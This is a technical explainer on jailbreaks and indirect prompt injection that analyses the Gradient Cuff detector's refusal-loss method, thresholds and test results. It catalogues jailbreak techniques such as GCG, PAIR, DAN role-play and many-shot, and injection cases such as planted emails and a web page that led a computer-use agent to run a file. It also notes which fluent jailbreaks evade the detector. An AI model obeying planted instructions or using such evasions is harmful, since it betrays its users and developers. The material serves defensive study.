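# Refusal-loss and token-level jailbreak detectors, compared with prompt injection detection

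## Jailbreaks, indirect prompt injection and what a detector measures

Jailbreaks and prompt injections are attacks on software that runs on large language models, such as chatbots, coding assistants and email agents. A jailbreak is a prompt written to make a model produce something its safety training would otherwise make it refuse. In an indirect prompt injection, a third party plants instructions in something the model reads for a user, such as an email, a web page or the result of a tool. To stop either attack, developers often put a detector in front of the model. The detector computes a score from the text and blocks the text when the score crosses a threshold.

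Jailbreak detectors and prompt injection detectors measure different things. Gradient Cuff and Token Highlighter, both jailbreak detectors, compute a score from the model they protect. The score reflects how close that model is to refusing or complying. A prompt injection detector looks for text that should only be data but acts as an instruction. A model may readily comply with an instruction that it should not have taken from that source, which is the main reason a good detector for one attack can be nearly useless against the other.

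It is hard to say how common these attacks are in practice. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026) reported that OWASP, a security foundation that publishes ranked lists of software risks, put prompt injection first among the risks of language model applications in August 2026, for the third time running. According to Help Net Security's *OWASP 2026 LLM Top 10* (2026), votes by practitioners made up 75% of that ranking, and data from 6,639 recorded incidents made up the rest. On incidents alone, prompt injection would not have reached the top ten. OWASP attributes this to teams defending so hard against it that few clean cases enter the public databases. That may well be right, but a shortage of attackers would also produce a low count, so the ranking is mostly evidence of what practitioners worry about.

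### How a model reads a prompt, and why it refuses only some of the time

Software first splits a prompt into tokens, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. The language model then looks up an embedding for each token, a list of numbers learned in training (several thousand in a mid-sized model), and does all later computation on these numbers. A token is either in the prompt or not, but its embedding can be changed by any amount. A program can therefore shift an embedding slightly, as Gradient Cuff does, or shrink it, as Token Highlighter does. Multiplying an embedding by 0.5, for example, partly removes the token.

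From the embeddings the model computes a number for every token in its vocabulary, higher for tokens that are likelier to come next. Software turns these numbers into probabilities, draws one token at random according to them, adds it to the text and repeats the process. A setting named temperature controls how random the draw is. If z_i is the model's number for token i and T is the temperature, the probability of drawing that token is

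p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Suppose a model can open its reply to a borderline request with only two words, "Sorry" with a value of 2 and "Sure" with a value of 1. At a temperature of 1, it opens with "Sure" about 27% of the time. This falls to 12% at a temperature of 0.5 and rises to 38% at 2. As the temperature approaches zero, the model opens with "Sorry" every time. Other settings also affect which token is chosen. Top-p sampling, for example, limits the choice to the most likely tokens.

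The rest of a reply tends to follow from its opening, so a reply that begins with an apology usually goes on to refuse. Because replies are sampled randomly, the same prompt can produce seven refusals and then three full answers. Each prompt therefore has a probability of refusal, which Gradient Cuff first estimates by sampling several replies.

Language models learn to refuse requests in the later stages of training. In the first stage, pre-training, a model learns to predict text, and at the end of it the model will continue almost anything. Developers then fine-tune it on examples of good answers and on human judgements about which of several answers is better. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea et al., 2025), a taxonomy of attacks published by the US standards agency NIST, describes these later stages as a way to curb harmful output, and says attackers can target them to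 recover the underlying abilities. On this account, safety training makes a capability less likely to appear but does not necessarily remove it.

"Jailbroken: How Does LLM Safety Training Fail?" gives two explanations of why hand-written jailbreaks work. One is mismatched generalisation, where a model may understand text in a cipher or a rare language even though its safety training included no such text. The other is competing objectives, where a prompt makes the model's training to follow instructions conflict with its training to refuse. Researchers test detectors on a fairly stable set of attacks, most of which exploit one of these weaknesses or search automatically for a text that does.

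- GCG (Greedy Coordinate Gradient) uses the model's own gradients to search for a string of tokens, usually gibberish, that makes an agreeing reply likely when it follows a harmful request.
- AutoDAN breeds new jailbreaks from hand-written ones with a genetic algorithm and keeps them readable.
- PAIR (Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement) has a second language model propose a jailbreak, read the target's reply and try again.
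- TAP (Tree of Attacks with Pruning) works like PAIR but follows several lines of rewriting at once and drops the weak ones.
- Encodings and translations put the request into a form, such as base64 or a less common language, that the model can read and its safety training barely covered.
- Many-shot attacks fill a long prompt with invented exchanges in which an assistant complies, and put the real request at the end.
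- Role-play templates such as DAN ("Do Anything Now") ask the model to answer as a character to whom the rules do not apply.

Surface features do not reliably identify these attacks. *SoK* (Rababah, Wu and colleagues, 2024), a survey of attacks through prompts, reports that jailbreak prompts are usually about three times as long as ordinary ones and contain more toxic language. A filter on length and vocabulary would take little compute, but the survey also notes that many ordinary prompts share words and whole sentences with jailbreaks, and that jailbreaks with little toxic language can still draw toxic replies. GCG strings look like noise, which a filter can measure as perplexity, roughly how improbable a text is under a language model. But as Vassilev and colleagues point out, an attacker can search for strings that also have low perplexity.

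Some jailbreak strings found using open-weight models also work on closed models, so keeping a model's weights secret is only a partial defence. A jailbreak can also build up over several turns, as in the Crescendo attack, where the attacker begins with innocent-looking messages and works towards the harmful request. A detector that scores each message separately may flag none of them.

Vassilev and colleagues also warn that detectors built on language models may fail on the same inputs as the models they monitor. This concern applies directly to a detector that computes its score from the protected model itself. If it measured only whether the model refuses, it would catch exactly the attacks that would have failed anyway. It needs another signal that is still present when an attack succeeds, and finding one is the central problem in designing Gradient Cuff and Token Highlighter.

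### Four numbers for judging a detector

Suppose a detector gives each prompt in a test set a score between 0 and 1. The four attacks score 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, and the five harmless prompts score 0.7, 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of attacks that the detector flags, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless prompts that it flags. Both depend on the score threshold for flagging a prompt.

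| Threshold | Attacks flagged | TPR | Harmless prompts flagged | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 2 of 4 | 50% | 0 of 5 | 0% |
| 0.5 | 3 of 4 | 75% | 1 of 5 | 20% |
| 0.25 | 4 of 4 | 100% | 2 of 5 | 40% |

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots TPR against FPR over all thresholds, and the area under it, the AUROC, summarizes the detector across those thresholds. The AUROC equals the chance that a random attack scores above a random harmless input, so a detector that guesses gets 0.5 and a perfect one gets 1. In the example there are 4 × 5 = 20 pairs of an attack and a harmless prompt. The attacks at 0.9 and 0.8 each score above all five harmless prompts, the one at 0.6 scores above four, and the one at 0.3 scores above three. That makes 17 of 20 pairs, or an AUROC of 0.85.

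AUROC is convenient for ranking detectors, but it averages the TPR over all FPRs, including those too high to use in practice. An operator who can accept false alarms on at most 1% of benign prompts needs to know the TPR at a 1% FPR, which can differ greatly between two detectors with the same AUROC.

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attacks that achieve the attacker's goal, so it measures the whole system, not just the detector. Suppose that without a detector, the attacks that score 0.8 and 0.3 succeed against the protected model and the model refuses the other two, giving an ASR of 50%. A detector with a threshold of 0.5 blocks the attack at 0.8 but misses the one at 0.3, which lowers the ASR to 25%. If the attacks at 0.9 and 0.8 had been the two that succeeded, the same detector would have lowered the ASR to zero, even though its TPR is 75% in both cases.

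Some researchers count a prompt as caught if either the detector flags it or the protected model refuses it. In the version of the example where the model refuses the attack at 0.3, this raises the TPR from 75% to 100% with no change to the detector. It can also raise the FPR, because the model may refuse harmless prompts too. Two published TPRs are therefore comparable only if they treat refusals the same way.

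ASR also depends on how success is judged. For a jailbreak, evaluators use human raters, a list of refusal phrases or another model to decide whether the reply contained the harmful content requested, and these methods give different results. Success is often easier to check for an injection, for example by looking in a log to see whether the agent sent the email the attacker asked for.

The harmless inputs in a test matter as much as the attacks. A jailbreak detector should be tested on ordinary user requests, including ones that sound harmful, such as how to kill a frozen program. An injection detector should be tested on ordinary emails, web pages and tool results. A false positive rate of 1% on users' questions is therefore almost no guide to how often the same detector would block a newsletter.

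### Attacker, victim and broken rule

The prompt that reaches a model inside an application usually has several authors. In an email assistant, the developer writes a system prompt with standing instructions on task and tone, the user types a request, and the software fetches emails that strangers wrote. The application joins these texts into one sequence of tokens and passes it to the model.

Vassilev and colleagues trace many of the security holes in such applications to this arrangement. The model receives instructions and data through the same channel, so an attacker can put instructions in the data. They compare this to SQL injection, in which text entered in a web form runs as a database command. Developers can wrap untrusted text in tags and tell the model to be careful with it, but the tags are also tokens, and only training makes the model respect them.

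In a jailbreak, the attacker is the user, who needs only the ability to send prompts, called "query access" in NIST's taxonomy. The user gets around a rule that the developer trained into the model. Since the user gets what they asked for, the harm falls on the developer, whose policy was bypassed, and on anyone who suffers from the output.

In an indirect prompt injection, the attacker is a third party with resource control, the ability to change some content that the model will read. The attacker may never touch the application, and the user has done nothing wrong. Vassilev and colleagues observe that the primary user is often the one harmed. Researchers have shown that planted text can make a system summarise a source falsely, hide other sources, send its user to a fraudulent site or hand over private data. These attacks violate the rule that the assistant acts for its user and treats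 the content it reads as information rather than instructions. Safety training, by contrast, mostly concerns what a model should refuse to do for anyone.

Direct prompt injection lies between jailbreaks and indirect prompt injection. A user types instructions that try to override those of the application's developer, for instance to make a shop's support assistant reveal its system prompt or do the user's homework. The attacker is the user, as in a jailbreak, but the output may be completely harmless.

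The term "prompt injection" dates from 2022. Sander Schulhoff's Learn Prompting essay *Prompt Injection vs. Jailbreaking* credits Riley Goodside with first publicising such attacks that year and the programmer Simon Willison with coining the term. The security firm Preamble had found the attacks independently but did not disclose them at first. Schulhoff credits Kai Greshake with indirect prompt injection, which Greshake and his colleagues introduced in 2023. The indirect form expanded the possible attackers from an application's users to anyone whose writing the application might read.

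In March 2024, Willison (2024) wrote a post objecting to the frequent use of "prompt injection" to mean jailbreaking. The web page *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* reproduces his definitions of both terms. Prompt injection attacks an application by joining untrusted input to a trusted prompt written by its developer. Jailbreaking tries to subvert the safety filters in the model itself. By analogy with SQL injection, Willison counts an attack as prompt injection only if trusted and untrusted strings are joined.

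Joining trusted and untrusted text is necessary for prompt injection but not sufficient, so the test can rule injection out but cannot confirm it. A user who gets forbidden output from a model with no system prompt has jailbroken it without injecting anything. But nearly every chatbot on the market has a system prompt, so nearly every jailbreak in practice involves some joining of trusted and untrusted text. If joining were sufficient, the distinction between jailbreaks and injection would disappear as soon as a company added a line of instructions to its chatbot. Classifying a particular attack therefore still requires looking at which rule the attacker is trying to break.

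### The dispute over terms

Not everyone treats jailbreaking and prompt injection as separate kinds of attack, and OWASP's wording has changed over time. OWASP's *LLM01*, an older entry on prompt injection, uses "jailbreaking" as another name for direct prompt injection. *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection* instead describes jailbreaking as one form of prompt injection. The 2026 edition has since replaced the 2025 list. As Infosecurity Magazine paraphrases its definition, prompt injection occurs when input from a legitimate user or a malicious actor alters a model's behaviour in ways that the application's developer did not intend. That definition does not require texts to be joined, and it covers jailbreaks.

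Help Net Security reports that the new edition also extends the entry to instructions hidden in images and audio. A detector that reads only text will miss these. Once a model can call tools and keep a memory between sessions, OWASP covers the risk in a separate list for agents, the Agentic Top 10.

NIST's taxonomy has moved towards separating jailbreaking from prompt injection. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a short note on an earlier edition, Willison complained that NIST had wrongly made jailbreaking a subset of prompt injection. The March 2025 edition comes close to his position. Its glossary defines prompt injection as an attack that joins untrusted input with a prompt from a "higher-trust party", which is almost Willison's criterion. It defines a jailbreak as a "direct prompting attack" (an attack by the primary user) that aims to get around restrictions on output. Direct prompt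 injection is also a direct prompting attack, but the glossary does not treat jailbreaks as a subset of it.

Vassilev and colleagues still use the older scheme in places. They give direct prompting attacks the catalogue number that their index lists under "Prompt Injection", and in discussing defences they write "direct prompt injection" for attacks that include jailbreaks. They also list jailbreaking among the techniques of indirect injection, although their own glossary says only the primary user can carry out a jailbreak. I would not read much into these slips, except that the distinction is hard to apply consistently, even for people who have just made it.

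There is a reasonable case for the broad usage. Someone who runs a chatbot cares that hostile text made it misbehave, and may care little about whose rule it broke. Pillar Security's *The terminology problem causing security teams real risks* accepts that both attacks manipulate a model through crafted input and that one heading makes for a simpler taxonomy. (MITRE's ATLAS catalogue of attacks also files jailbreaking under prompt injection, according to the firm.) Pillar's practical objection is that some vendors promise "prompt injection protection" without specifying which attacks they mean, so a buyer cannot tell whether the product covers jailbreaks, planted instructions or both. Pillar sells security products and has an interest in the argument, but the complaint also applies to research. If a detector's developers train and test it on examples of both attacks under one label, its overall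 score will not show which attack it misses.

Schulhoff held the broad view when he wrote the paper on HackAPrompt, a public competition in attacking models, but gave it up after an online discussion with Willison, Greshake and others. His example shows how the categories overlap. A website recommends books and asks visitors to describe their personality, but a visitor instead types an order to write a threat against a politician. This is direct prompt injection because the visitor has overridden the developer's instruction. If the model writes the threat, its safety training has failed too. IBM's *What is a prompt injection attack?* sensibly treats prompt injection and jailbreaking as distinct techniques, though an injection can be used to jailbreak a model and jailbreaking tactics can help an injection succeed.

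The narrow definitions are more useful for choosing a detector because they reflect what it has to measure. Under them, direct prompt injection doesn't belong to a single category. If the user wants forbidden output, a measure of refusal may detect the attack. If the user only wants a shop's chatbot to do homework, the model has no reason to refuse, so the detector has to look for a conflict with the developer's instructions.

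### Four cases

Four cases illustrate the differences. In case A, a user disguises a harmful request. In case B, an email tells an assistant to forward invoices. In case C, a web page tells an agent to do something plainly harmful. In case D, a harmless document happens to contain instructions.

| Case | Who wrote the instruction | Where it enters | Would the model refuse it if its user asked plainly? | Rule it breaks |
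|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Disguised harmful request | The user | The user's prompt | Yes | Safety training |
| B. Email about invoices | A third party | Data | No | The user's authority |
| C. Web page with a harmful order | A third party | Data | Yes | Both |
| D. Recipe | An honest author | Data | No | None |

In case A, a user asks how to make a nerve agent, with the method written as dialogue in a play. The model would almost certainly refuse a plain request, and the disguise is meant to make refusal less likely. A detector that works from the protected model can look for the refusal that the wording has suppressed. Searching for instructions hidden in data would not help, because there is no data. The user is entitled to give instructions, and the problem is what this one asks for.

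In Case B, a user asks an assistant to summarise the morning's email, and one message contains a sentence telling the assistant to forward this month's invoices to an outside address. Nothing in the sentence is harmful, and if the user had typed it, the assistant ought to obey. Any detector that sees only the sentence cannot distinguish the attack from the user's own request, because identical input gets an identical score (or the same distribution of scores, if the method involves sampling). The two differ in who wrote the words, and the detector can use that difference only if the application indicates which part of the prompt is data.

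An indirect prompt injection can be a plain request. In 2024 the security researcher Johann Rehberger tested Claude Computer Use, a demonstration system in which Anthropic's model operates a desktop computer. As Willison recounts, Rehberger set up a web page containing a request for the agent to download a file and run it. Users ask their computers to do the same thing every day. This request was dangerous because of the file and because it came from a stranger, neither of which is apparent from the wording.

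In case C, a user asks an agent to compare hotel prices, and one of the pages contains an instruction to send threats to everyone in the user's address book. This is an indirect injection because the instruction comes from a third party, but the model should refuse it even from its own user. The page's author may use role-play or another disguise to get past the safety training. Real Python cites planted text with jailbreak framing as the overlap between jailbreaks and prompt injections. Either kind of detector could in principle catch this attack. A jailbreak detector used against injections will therefore look better than it is on a test set full of such cases, since its results there are little evidence of how it would do on case B.

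Case D tests for false alarms. A user asks how long a cake needs in the oven, and the assistant opens a recipe that consists almost entirely of commands. In the table, D differs from B only in its author and in the rule it breaks, neither of which a detector can observe directly. Grammar does not distinguish the two cases either. The addressee may help, since the recipe addresses a cook and the planted sentence addresses the assistant. But this clue is not fully reliable, because an email from a real supplier may ask the reader to send invoices to a new address, and the assistant should report that request in its summary without acting on it. Another approach is to check whether the text has diverted the model from the user's task, regardless of the text's form.

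Even that depends on the task. If the user asks the assistant to follow the recipe and order the ingredients, the user has authorized the document's instructions, and an assistant that ignored them would be failing at its job. The same holds for a coding agent told to install a program according to its manual. A detector that receives the document without the user's request cannot determine whether the user has authorized the instructions in it.

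## Scoring a prompt by refusal loss: Gradient Cuff

*Gradient Cuff* (Hu, Chen and Ho, 2024) presents a two-step detector designed to catch attacks like case A, in which a user disguises a request that the model would normally refuse. The sampling step draws several replies to a prompt and rejects the prompt if more than half are refusals. If the prompt passes, the gradient step shifts its embeddings slightly in random directions and measures how much the refusal rate changes. A large change counts as a sign of a jailbreak.

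The idea for Gradient Cuff came from a plot by Hu and colleagues. They shifted the embeddings of harmless prompts and GCG jailbreaks along two random directions and plotted the average refusal rate at each point as a surface, which was steeper for the jailbreaks. A natural explanation is that a jailbreak alters a forbidden request just enough to get an answer, so it stays close to prompts that the model still refuses, and a small shift often brings the refusal back. A harmless request, such as one for a love poem, has no refusals nearby. If this difference holds in general, steepness gives a refusal-based detector the signal it needs, one that is still present when the attack succeeds.

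GCG is probably the most favourable case for this idea, because it searches for exact tokens and there is little reason to expect the resulting strings to still work once disturbed. Fluent jailbreaks may be more robust. The main tests cover both kinds on two open-weight chat models from 2023, each with about seven billion parameters. One is Meta's LLaMA-2-7B-Chat, and the other is Vicuna-7B-V1.5, which its developers made by fine-tuning LLaMA-2 on 70,000 conversations that users had shared (LLaMA-2 and Vicuna for short).

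### The sampling step

Let x be a prompt, y a reply that the protected model samples for it, and JB(y) an indicator that equals 1 if the reply is a refusal and 0 if it is not. The refusal loss φ(x) is the probability that the model does not refuse:

φ(x) = 1 − E[JB(y)]

Nobody can compute this probability exactly, since that would mean adding up the probabilities of all possible replies. The detector therefore samples N replies and uses the share that are not refusals:

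f(x) = 1 − (1/N) Σ JB(y_i)

In the Gradient Cuff paper, JB = 1 means that the model refused and the jailbreak failed. This is easy to misread, because JB looks like an abbreviation of "jailbreak" and the paper calls the phrases it searches for "jailbreak keywords". The project page by TrustSafeAI, the authors' group on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, uses the opposite coding, with 1 for a successful jailbreak. Both versions produce the same refusal loss, but combining the formula from one with the coding from the other produces a detector that rejects the prompts the model readily answers.

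The sampling step rejects a prompt if f(x) is below 0.5. The main experiments use N = 10, so a prompt that draws three refusals has f = 0.7 and goes on to the gradient step. If a prompt draws six, f = 0.4 and the system returns a fixed refusal. Five refusals give exactly 0.5, so the prompt still goes on to the gradient step.

The model would have refused most of the prompts this step rejects anyway, but the step also blocks some attacks that would have succeeded. Suppose the model refuses a prompt 60% of the time. Without a detector, an attacker gets an answer on 40% of attempts. With the sampling step, the prompt passes only if at most five of the ten sampled replies are refusals, which happens about 37% of the time. The final reply must then also be an answer, so the attacker succeeds on about 15% of attempts. The step can also wrongly reject a prompt that the model usually answers. If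 the model refuses a prompt 40% of the time, there is about a 17% chance that six or more of the ten sampled replies are refusals.

Gradient Cuff depends on recognising refusals. Hu and colleagues search the reply for a short list of English phrases such as "I'm sorry", "I cannot" and "I am unable to", and count it as a refusal if any of them appears. This rule can mistake an answer for a refusal. If a user asks for a letter of apology to a neighbour, nearly every good reply will contain "I'm sorry", so the detector will reject a harmless request in its first step. The rule can also miss refusals in other languages. A refusal in German contains none of the phrases and counts as an answer, which matters because one of the six attacks in the tests translates requests into other languages.

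Refusals also differ between models. *SelfDefend* (2024), a study of another jailbreak defence, uses separate lists of refusal phrases for different model families. Its list for GPT and Claude includes "illegal", and its list for Mistral includes "focus on". Gradient Cuff's list has neither. *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) calls a complete list of refusals intractable and describes the usual alternative, a second language model that judges each reply. This would take a lot of computation in Gradient Cuff, which classifies up to 110 replies for every prompt.

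### Estimating the gradient

The gradient of a function is a list of slopes, one for each number in the input, and its norm, or length, is the square root of the sum of the squared slopes. Software normally computes gradients by backpropagation, which follows the effect of a small change through every stage of a calculation. Backpropagation does not work here because, between the embeddings and f(x), the model draws tokens at random and a program searches the result for phrases. A tiny change in the input either changes a token or leaves it alone, so there is no slope to pass back. The underlying probability φ(x) may well vary smoothly with the embeddings, but the detector can only estimate it from samples.

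Hu and colleagues therefore use a zeroth-order estimate of the gradient, which needs only values of the function. For a function of one number, this means evaluating it at x and at a nearby point x + μ, then dividing the difference by μ. With thousands of inputs, they pick a random direction, measure the slope along it in the same way, and multiply the direction by that slope. They repeat this for several random directions and average the results.

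A prompt of n tokens is represented by n embeddings, each with d numbers. In both test models d is 4,096, so a 50-token prompt has 204,800 numbers that could vary separately. The detector reduces this to 4,096 by adding the same random vector to every embedding, which shifts the prompt's average embedding by that vector. Because every token gets the same shift, the detector cannot identify which token is responsible for the jailbreak.

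If u_1, …, u_P are the random directions, each made of d independent draws from a standard normal distribution, and x ⊕ μu_i is the prompt with μu_i added to every embedding, then the estimate is

g(x) = (1/P) Σ [(f(x ⊕ μu_i) − f(x)) / μ] · u_i

The gradient step rejects the prompt if the norm of g(x) is greater than a threshold t. The main experiments use μ = 0.02 and P = 10. At this μ, each shift has a length of about 0.02 × √4096 = 1.28. The relative size of the shift depends on the length of the model's embeddings, so the same μ can perturb one model's embeddings much more than another's.

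Choosing μ involves a trade-off. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2020) explain in *A Primer on Zeroth-Order Optimization in Signal Processing and Machine Learning* that a large μ gives the slope of a smoothed version of the function, while a very small one lets noise dominate the difference between the two values. The noise in Gradient Cuff is considerable because with ten replies f can only move in steps of 0.1, and dividing by 0.02 multiplies any sampling error by 50.

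Ten directions are also very few for 4,096 dimensions. *A Theoretical and Empirical Comparison of Gradient Approximations in Derivative-Free Optimization* (Berahas, Cao and colleagues, 2019) concludes that matching the accuracy of changing each input in turn takes at least about as many random directions as there are dimensions. Its formula for a sufficient number gives about 5.9 million directions at d = 4,096, for an error of at most half the gradient's length with 90% probability. The true requirement may be far lower, but it is certainly more than ten.

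A bad estimate can still be good enough for a detector, because the detector uses only the length of the vector, and only to rank prompts. For a linear function, the squared length of g is on average (d + P + 1)/P times the squared length of the true gradient. With these settings, the estimate is about 20 times too long, but by the same factor for every prompt. The "gradient norm" in Gradient Cuff is best read as a score that tends to rise with steepness, not as a measurement of the gradient.

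### What Theorem 1 guarantees

Hu and colleagues prove a theorem about the accuracy of the estimate. Assume that the true gradient of φ does not change too abruptly, so that the difference between the gradients at two points is at most L times the distance between them. Then with a probability of at least 1 − δ, the estimate lies within ε of the true gradient, and both δ and ε can be made smaller with more replies and more directions. The proof gives the error as

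ε = √d · L · μ + r + √d · ε_f / μ

Here r is the error from using a limited number of directions, and ε_f is the error in f from using a limited number of replies. More directions reduce r and more replies reduce ε_f, but neither affects the first term, which shrinks only with μ. A smaller μ also increases the last term, so the scaling in the theorem's summary, where ε falls in proportion to 1/√P, requires a suitable choice of μ.

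The bound is too loose to be useful at the settings in the experiments. The factor √d/μ equals 3,200, so an error of only 0.1 in f adds 320 to ε, which is more than twice the detector's threshold on Vicuna. Errors of 0.1 are routine with ten replies. The proof in *Gradient Cuff* also has a gap. It follows the method of Berahas and colleagues, who assume that the noise stays within a fixed bound at every point where they evaluate the function, but it accounts for the chance of a large sampling error only at the original prompt, not at the ten shifted ones.

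Even with a repaired proof, the theorem would concern only the estimate. The detector relies on jailbreaks having steeper refusal losses than harmless prompts, which the theorem does not imply and only experiments can support.

### What the norm measures

A calculation that is not in the paper helps explain its numbers. Suppose the model answers a prompt every time, so f = 1, and all ten shifts make it refuse every time, so f = 0. Each difference is −1, and dividing by 0.02 gives −50. The estimate is −50 times the average of ten random vectors. Each coordinate of that average has a variance of 1/10, so the average's length is close to √(4096/10), or 20.24, and the estimate's norm is about 50 × 20.24 = 1,012.

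Hu and colleagues report the spread of norms for GCG prompts. On LLaMA-2, the highest value is 1,013.24, which is both the median and the 75th percentile. The match is too close to be a coincidence. On this reading, at least half of the GCG prompts went from all answers to all refusals under each of the ten shifts.

The match also implies that the implementation averages over the directions, although the formula printed in *Gradient Cuff* does not divide by P. Without that division, the same case would give a norm of about 10,120. Both works that the paper cites for the formula intend an average. Berahas and colleagues print the division, while Liu and colleagues describe an average but omit the division from their equation. Pin-Yu Chen is an author of both *Gradient Cuff* and the 2020 primer by Liu and colleagues, so the omission may have come from the primer. Anyone who codes the printed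 formula and uses the published thresholds will reject far too many prompts.

(The repetition of 1,013.24 suggests something else about the implementation. Ten fresh directions for each prompt would scatter the highest values by about 11 either way. Identical values to two decimal places are what one would expect if the program reused the same ten vectors.)

Random vectors in 4,096 dimensions are nearly at right angles to one another, which gives a simple formula for the general case. If c_i is the change in f under the i-th shift, the norm is about

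320 × √(c_1² + … + c_10²)

This equals 1,012 times the root mean square of the changes. The formula converts the paper's reported thresholds, 429.33 for LLaMA-2 and 131.19 for Vicuna, into changes in the refusal rate.

| Change in f over the ten shifts | Approximate norm | Above Vicuna's threshold? | Above LLaMA-2's threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One shift changes f by 0.1 | 32 | No | No |
| One shift changes f by 0.5 | 160 | Yes | No |
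| One shift changes f by 1 | 320 | Yes | No |
| Two shifts change f by 1 each | 453 | Yes | Yes |
| All ten change f by 0.3 | 304 | Yes | No |
| All ten change f by 0.5 | 506 | Yes | Yes |
| All ten change f by 1 | 1,012 | Yes | Yes |

LLaMA-2's threshold corresponds to a typical change of 42 percentage points in the refusal rate, and Vicuna's to 13 points. Vicuna's figure is uncomfortably small for a rate estimated from ten replies. If the model refuses a prompt 10% of the time wherever the shifts move it, the true surface is flat. Each estimate of f still has a variance of 0.1 × 0.9/10 = 0.009, so the difference between two estimates has a variance of 0.018, or a typical size of 0.13. Sampling noise alone therefore gives a norm of about 136, just above Vicuna's threshold. For a flat surface, the noise is greatest at a refusal rate of 50%, where it gives a norm of about 226, still well below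 LLaMA-2's threshold.

On Vicuna, then, the gradient step partly tests whether the model ever refuses the prompt. That may be useful, since a model seldom refuses a request for a poem even once in ten tries. But it doesn't measure steepness, and the sampling step already collects the data for it.

### Setting the threshold

The operator chooses an acceptable false positive rate σ, runs the detector on a validation set of harmless prompts, and sets t so that the two steps together reject no more than that share of them.

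Suppose there are 100 validation prompts, the target rejection rate is 5%, and the sampling step rejects two prompts. The target allows five rejections, so three remain for the gradient step. The program computes the norm for each of the other 98 prompts, sorts the norms from largest to smallest, and sets t equal to the fourth. The detector rejects only prompts whose norms are strictly greater than t, so it rejects the three with the largest norms, bringing the total to five. In the paper's notation, k is the whole number for which k − 1 ≤ 100 × 0.05 − 2 < k, so k = 4.

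The procedure can fail if the protected model refuses too readily. If the sampling step had rejected six of the 100 prompts, no value of t could lower the total rejection rate to 5%, because that step's cut-off is fixed at 0.5. The operator would have to accept a higher rate or change the cut-off.

The threshold t is set using harmless prompts, so the gap between the two published thresholds reflects how the models treat ordinary requests. A few per cent of harmless prompts on LLaMA-2 had norms of around 429 or more, because shifting their embeddings turned many answers into refusals. Such shifts had much less effect on Vicuna. A threshold for one model therefore doesn't indicate the right one for another. The threshold also has to change with the settings, because the largest possible norm is proportional to √(d/P)/μ.

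Later researchers have not always calibrated the threshold this way. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026) compares a new defence with Gradient Cuff at μ = 0.02 and N = P = 10, with a fixed threshold of 100, which is lower than either published threshold. On a model with 4,096-dimensional embeddings, this threshold corresponds to a typical change of ten percentage points in the refusal rate, which sampling noise often produces. The comparison could therefore show more detections and more false alarms for Gradient Cuff than a calibrated version would produce.

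### Results on six attacks

For the main test, Hu and colleagues took 100 harmful instructions from AdvBench, a collection released with the GCG attack, and turned each into a jailbreak with GCG, AutoDAN, PAIR, TAP, base64 encoding and translation. The translations were into German, French, Swedish and simplified Chinese, which the paper calls "low-resource" languages, though the label fits them poorly. The harmless prompts came from Chatbot Arena, a public site where users compare models. The researchers used 100 of these for testing and the rest to set the threshold. They sampled the models' replies at a temperature of 0.6 and averaged the results over five random seeds.

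With a target false positive rate of 5%, the share of prompts refused was as follows.

| Prompts | LLaMA-2 | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|
| GCG | 98.8% | 89.2% |
| AutoDAN | 84.2% | 49.2% |
| PAIR | 77.0% | 69.4% |
| TAP | 95.0% | 57.0% |
| Base64 | 80.2% | 100.0% |
| Translation | 94.6% | 81.1% |
| Average of the six attacks (TPR) | 88.3% | 74.3% |
| Harmless prompts (FPR) | 2.2% | 3.4% |

The results for Vicuna support the suspicion about fluent jailbreaks. AutoDAN, PAIR and TAP, the three attacks that write readable text, have the lowest detection rates, and more than half of the AutoDAN prompts got through. If a jailbreak reliably gets the model to comply, nearby prompts may work too. In that case f stays near 1 under every shift and the norm is small, so neither step flags the prompt.

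Hu and colleagues tested how much each step contributes by removing the gradient step and by running the whole detector at a stricter target.

| Version | LLaMA-2: TPR | LLaMA-2: FPR | Vicuna: TPR | Vicuna: FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling step alone | 69.8% | 1.2% | 29.6% | 0.8% |
| Both steps, 1% target | 79.7% | 1.2% | 53.6% | 1.0% |
| Both steps, 5% target | 88.3% | 2.2% | 74.3% | 3.4% |

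The comparison at the 1% target is the most informative because adding the gradient step barely changes the false positive rates. On Vicuna, the step raises detection by 24 points. The comparison doesn't show how much of that gain requires the gradient, because the sampling step's cut-off was always 0.5. A version that rejected any prompt with two refusals in ten, for instance, might have caught some of the same attacks with a tenth of the computation.

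Detection also depends heavily on the target false positive rate. In another experiment, Hu and colleagues ran the detector on Vicuna with a 3.4% target. Average detection was 66.5%, but detection of AutoDAN was 24.0%, half the rate at the 5% target. Many AutoDAN prompts evidently have gradient norms just above the threshold, so the detector misses them when the threshold rises slightly. On LLaMA-2, a looser target of 13.4% raised average detection from 88.3% to 96.8%, with a measured false positive rate of 7.0%.

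The false positive rates are imprecise. The paper's standard errors, 1.5 points on LLaMA-2 and 1.8 on Vicuna, match those expected from 100 prompts. The true rates could be about 5% and 7%, two standard errors above the reported ones. The choice of harmless prompts also favored the detector. Hu and colleagues dropped every conversation that the site's operators had flagged as toxic, along with very short prompts and those that were not instructions. Typical remaining prompts ask for Python code or a comic love poem. A request to explain how a poison works for a detective novel is more likely to trigger both steps, and this sample would contain few such prompts.

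A test on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions on many subjects, also shows how the detector affects ordinary users. Gradient Cuff does not alter the prompts it lets through, so any loss of accuracy comes from refusing exam questions. Vicuna answered 46.2% of the questions correctly with Gradient Cuff, compared with 48.7% with a perplexity filter set to a similar false positive rate.

### How much the detector adds

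The detection rates above include refusals by the protected model itself. Hu and colleagues count a prompt as refused if either the sampling step or the gradient step rejects it, or if it passes both and the model then refuses it. Vicuna with no detector refuses 23.3% of the attacks. Adding the sampling step raises this to only 29.6%, and adding the gradient step as well raises it to 74.3%. Gradient Cuff therefore stops about two thirds of the attacks that Vicuna would have answered.

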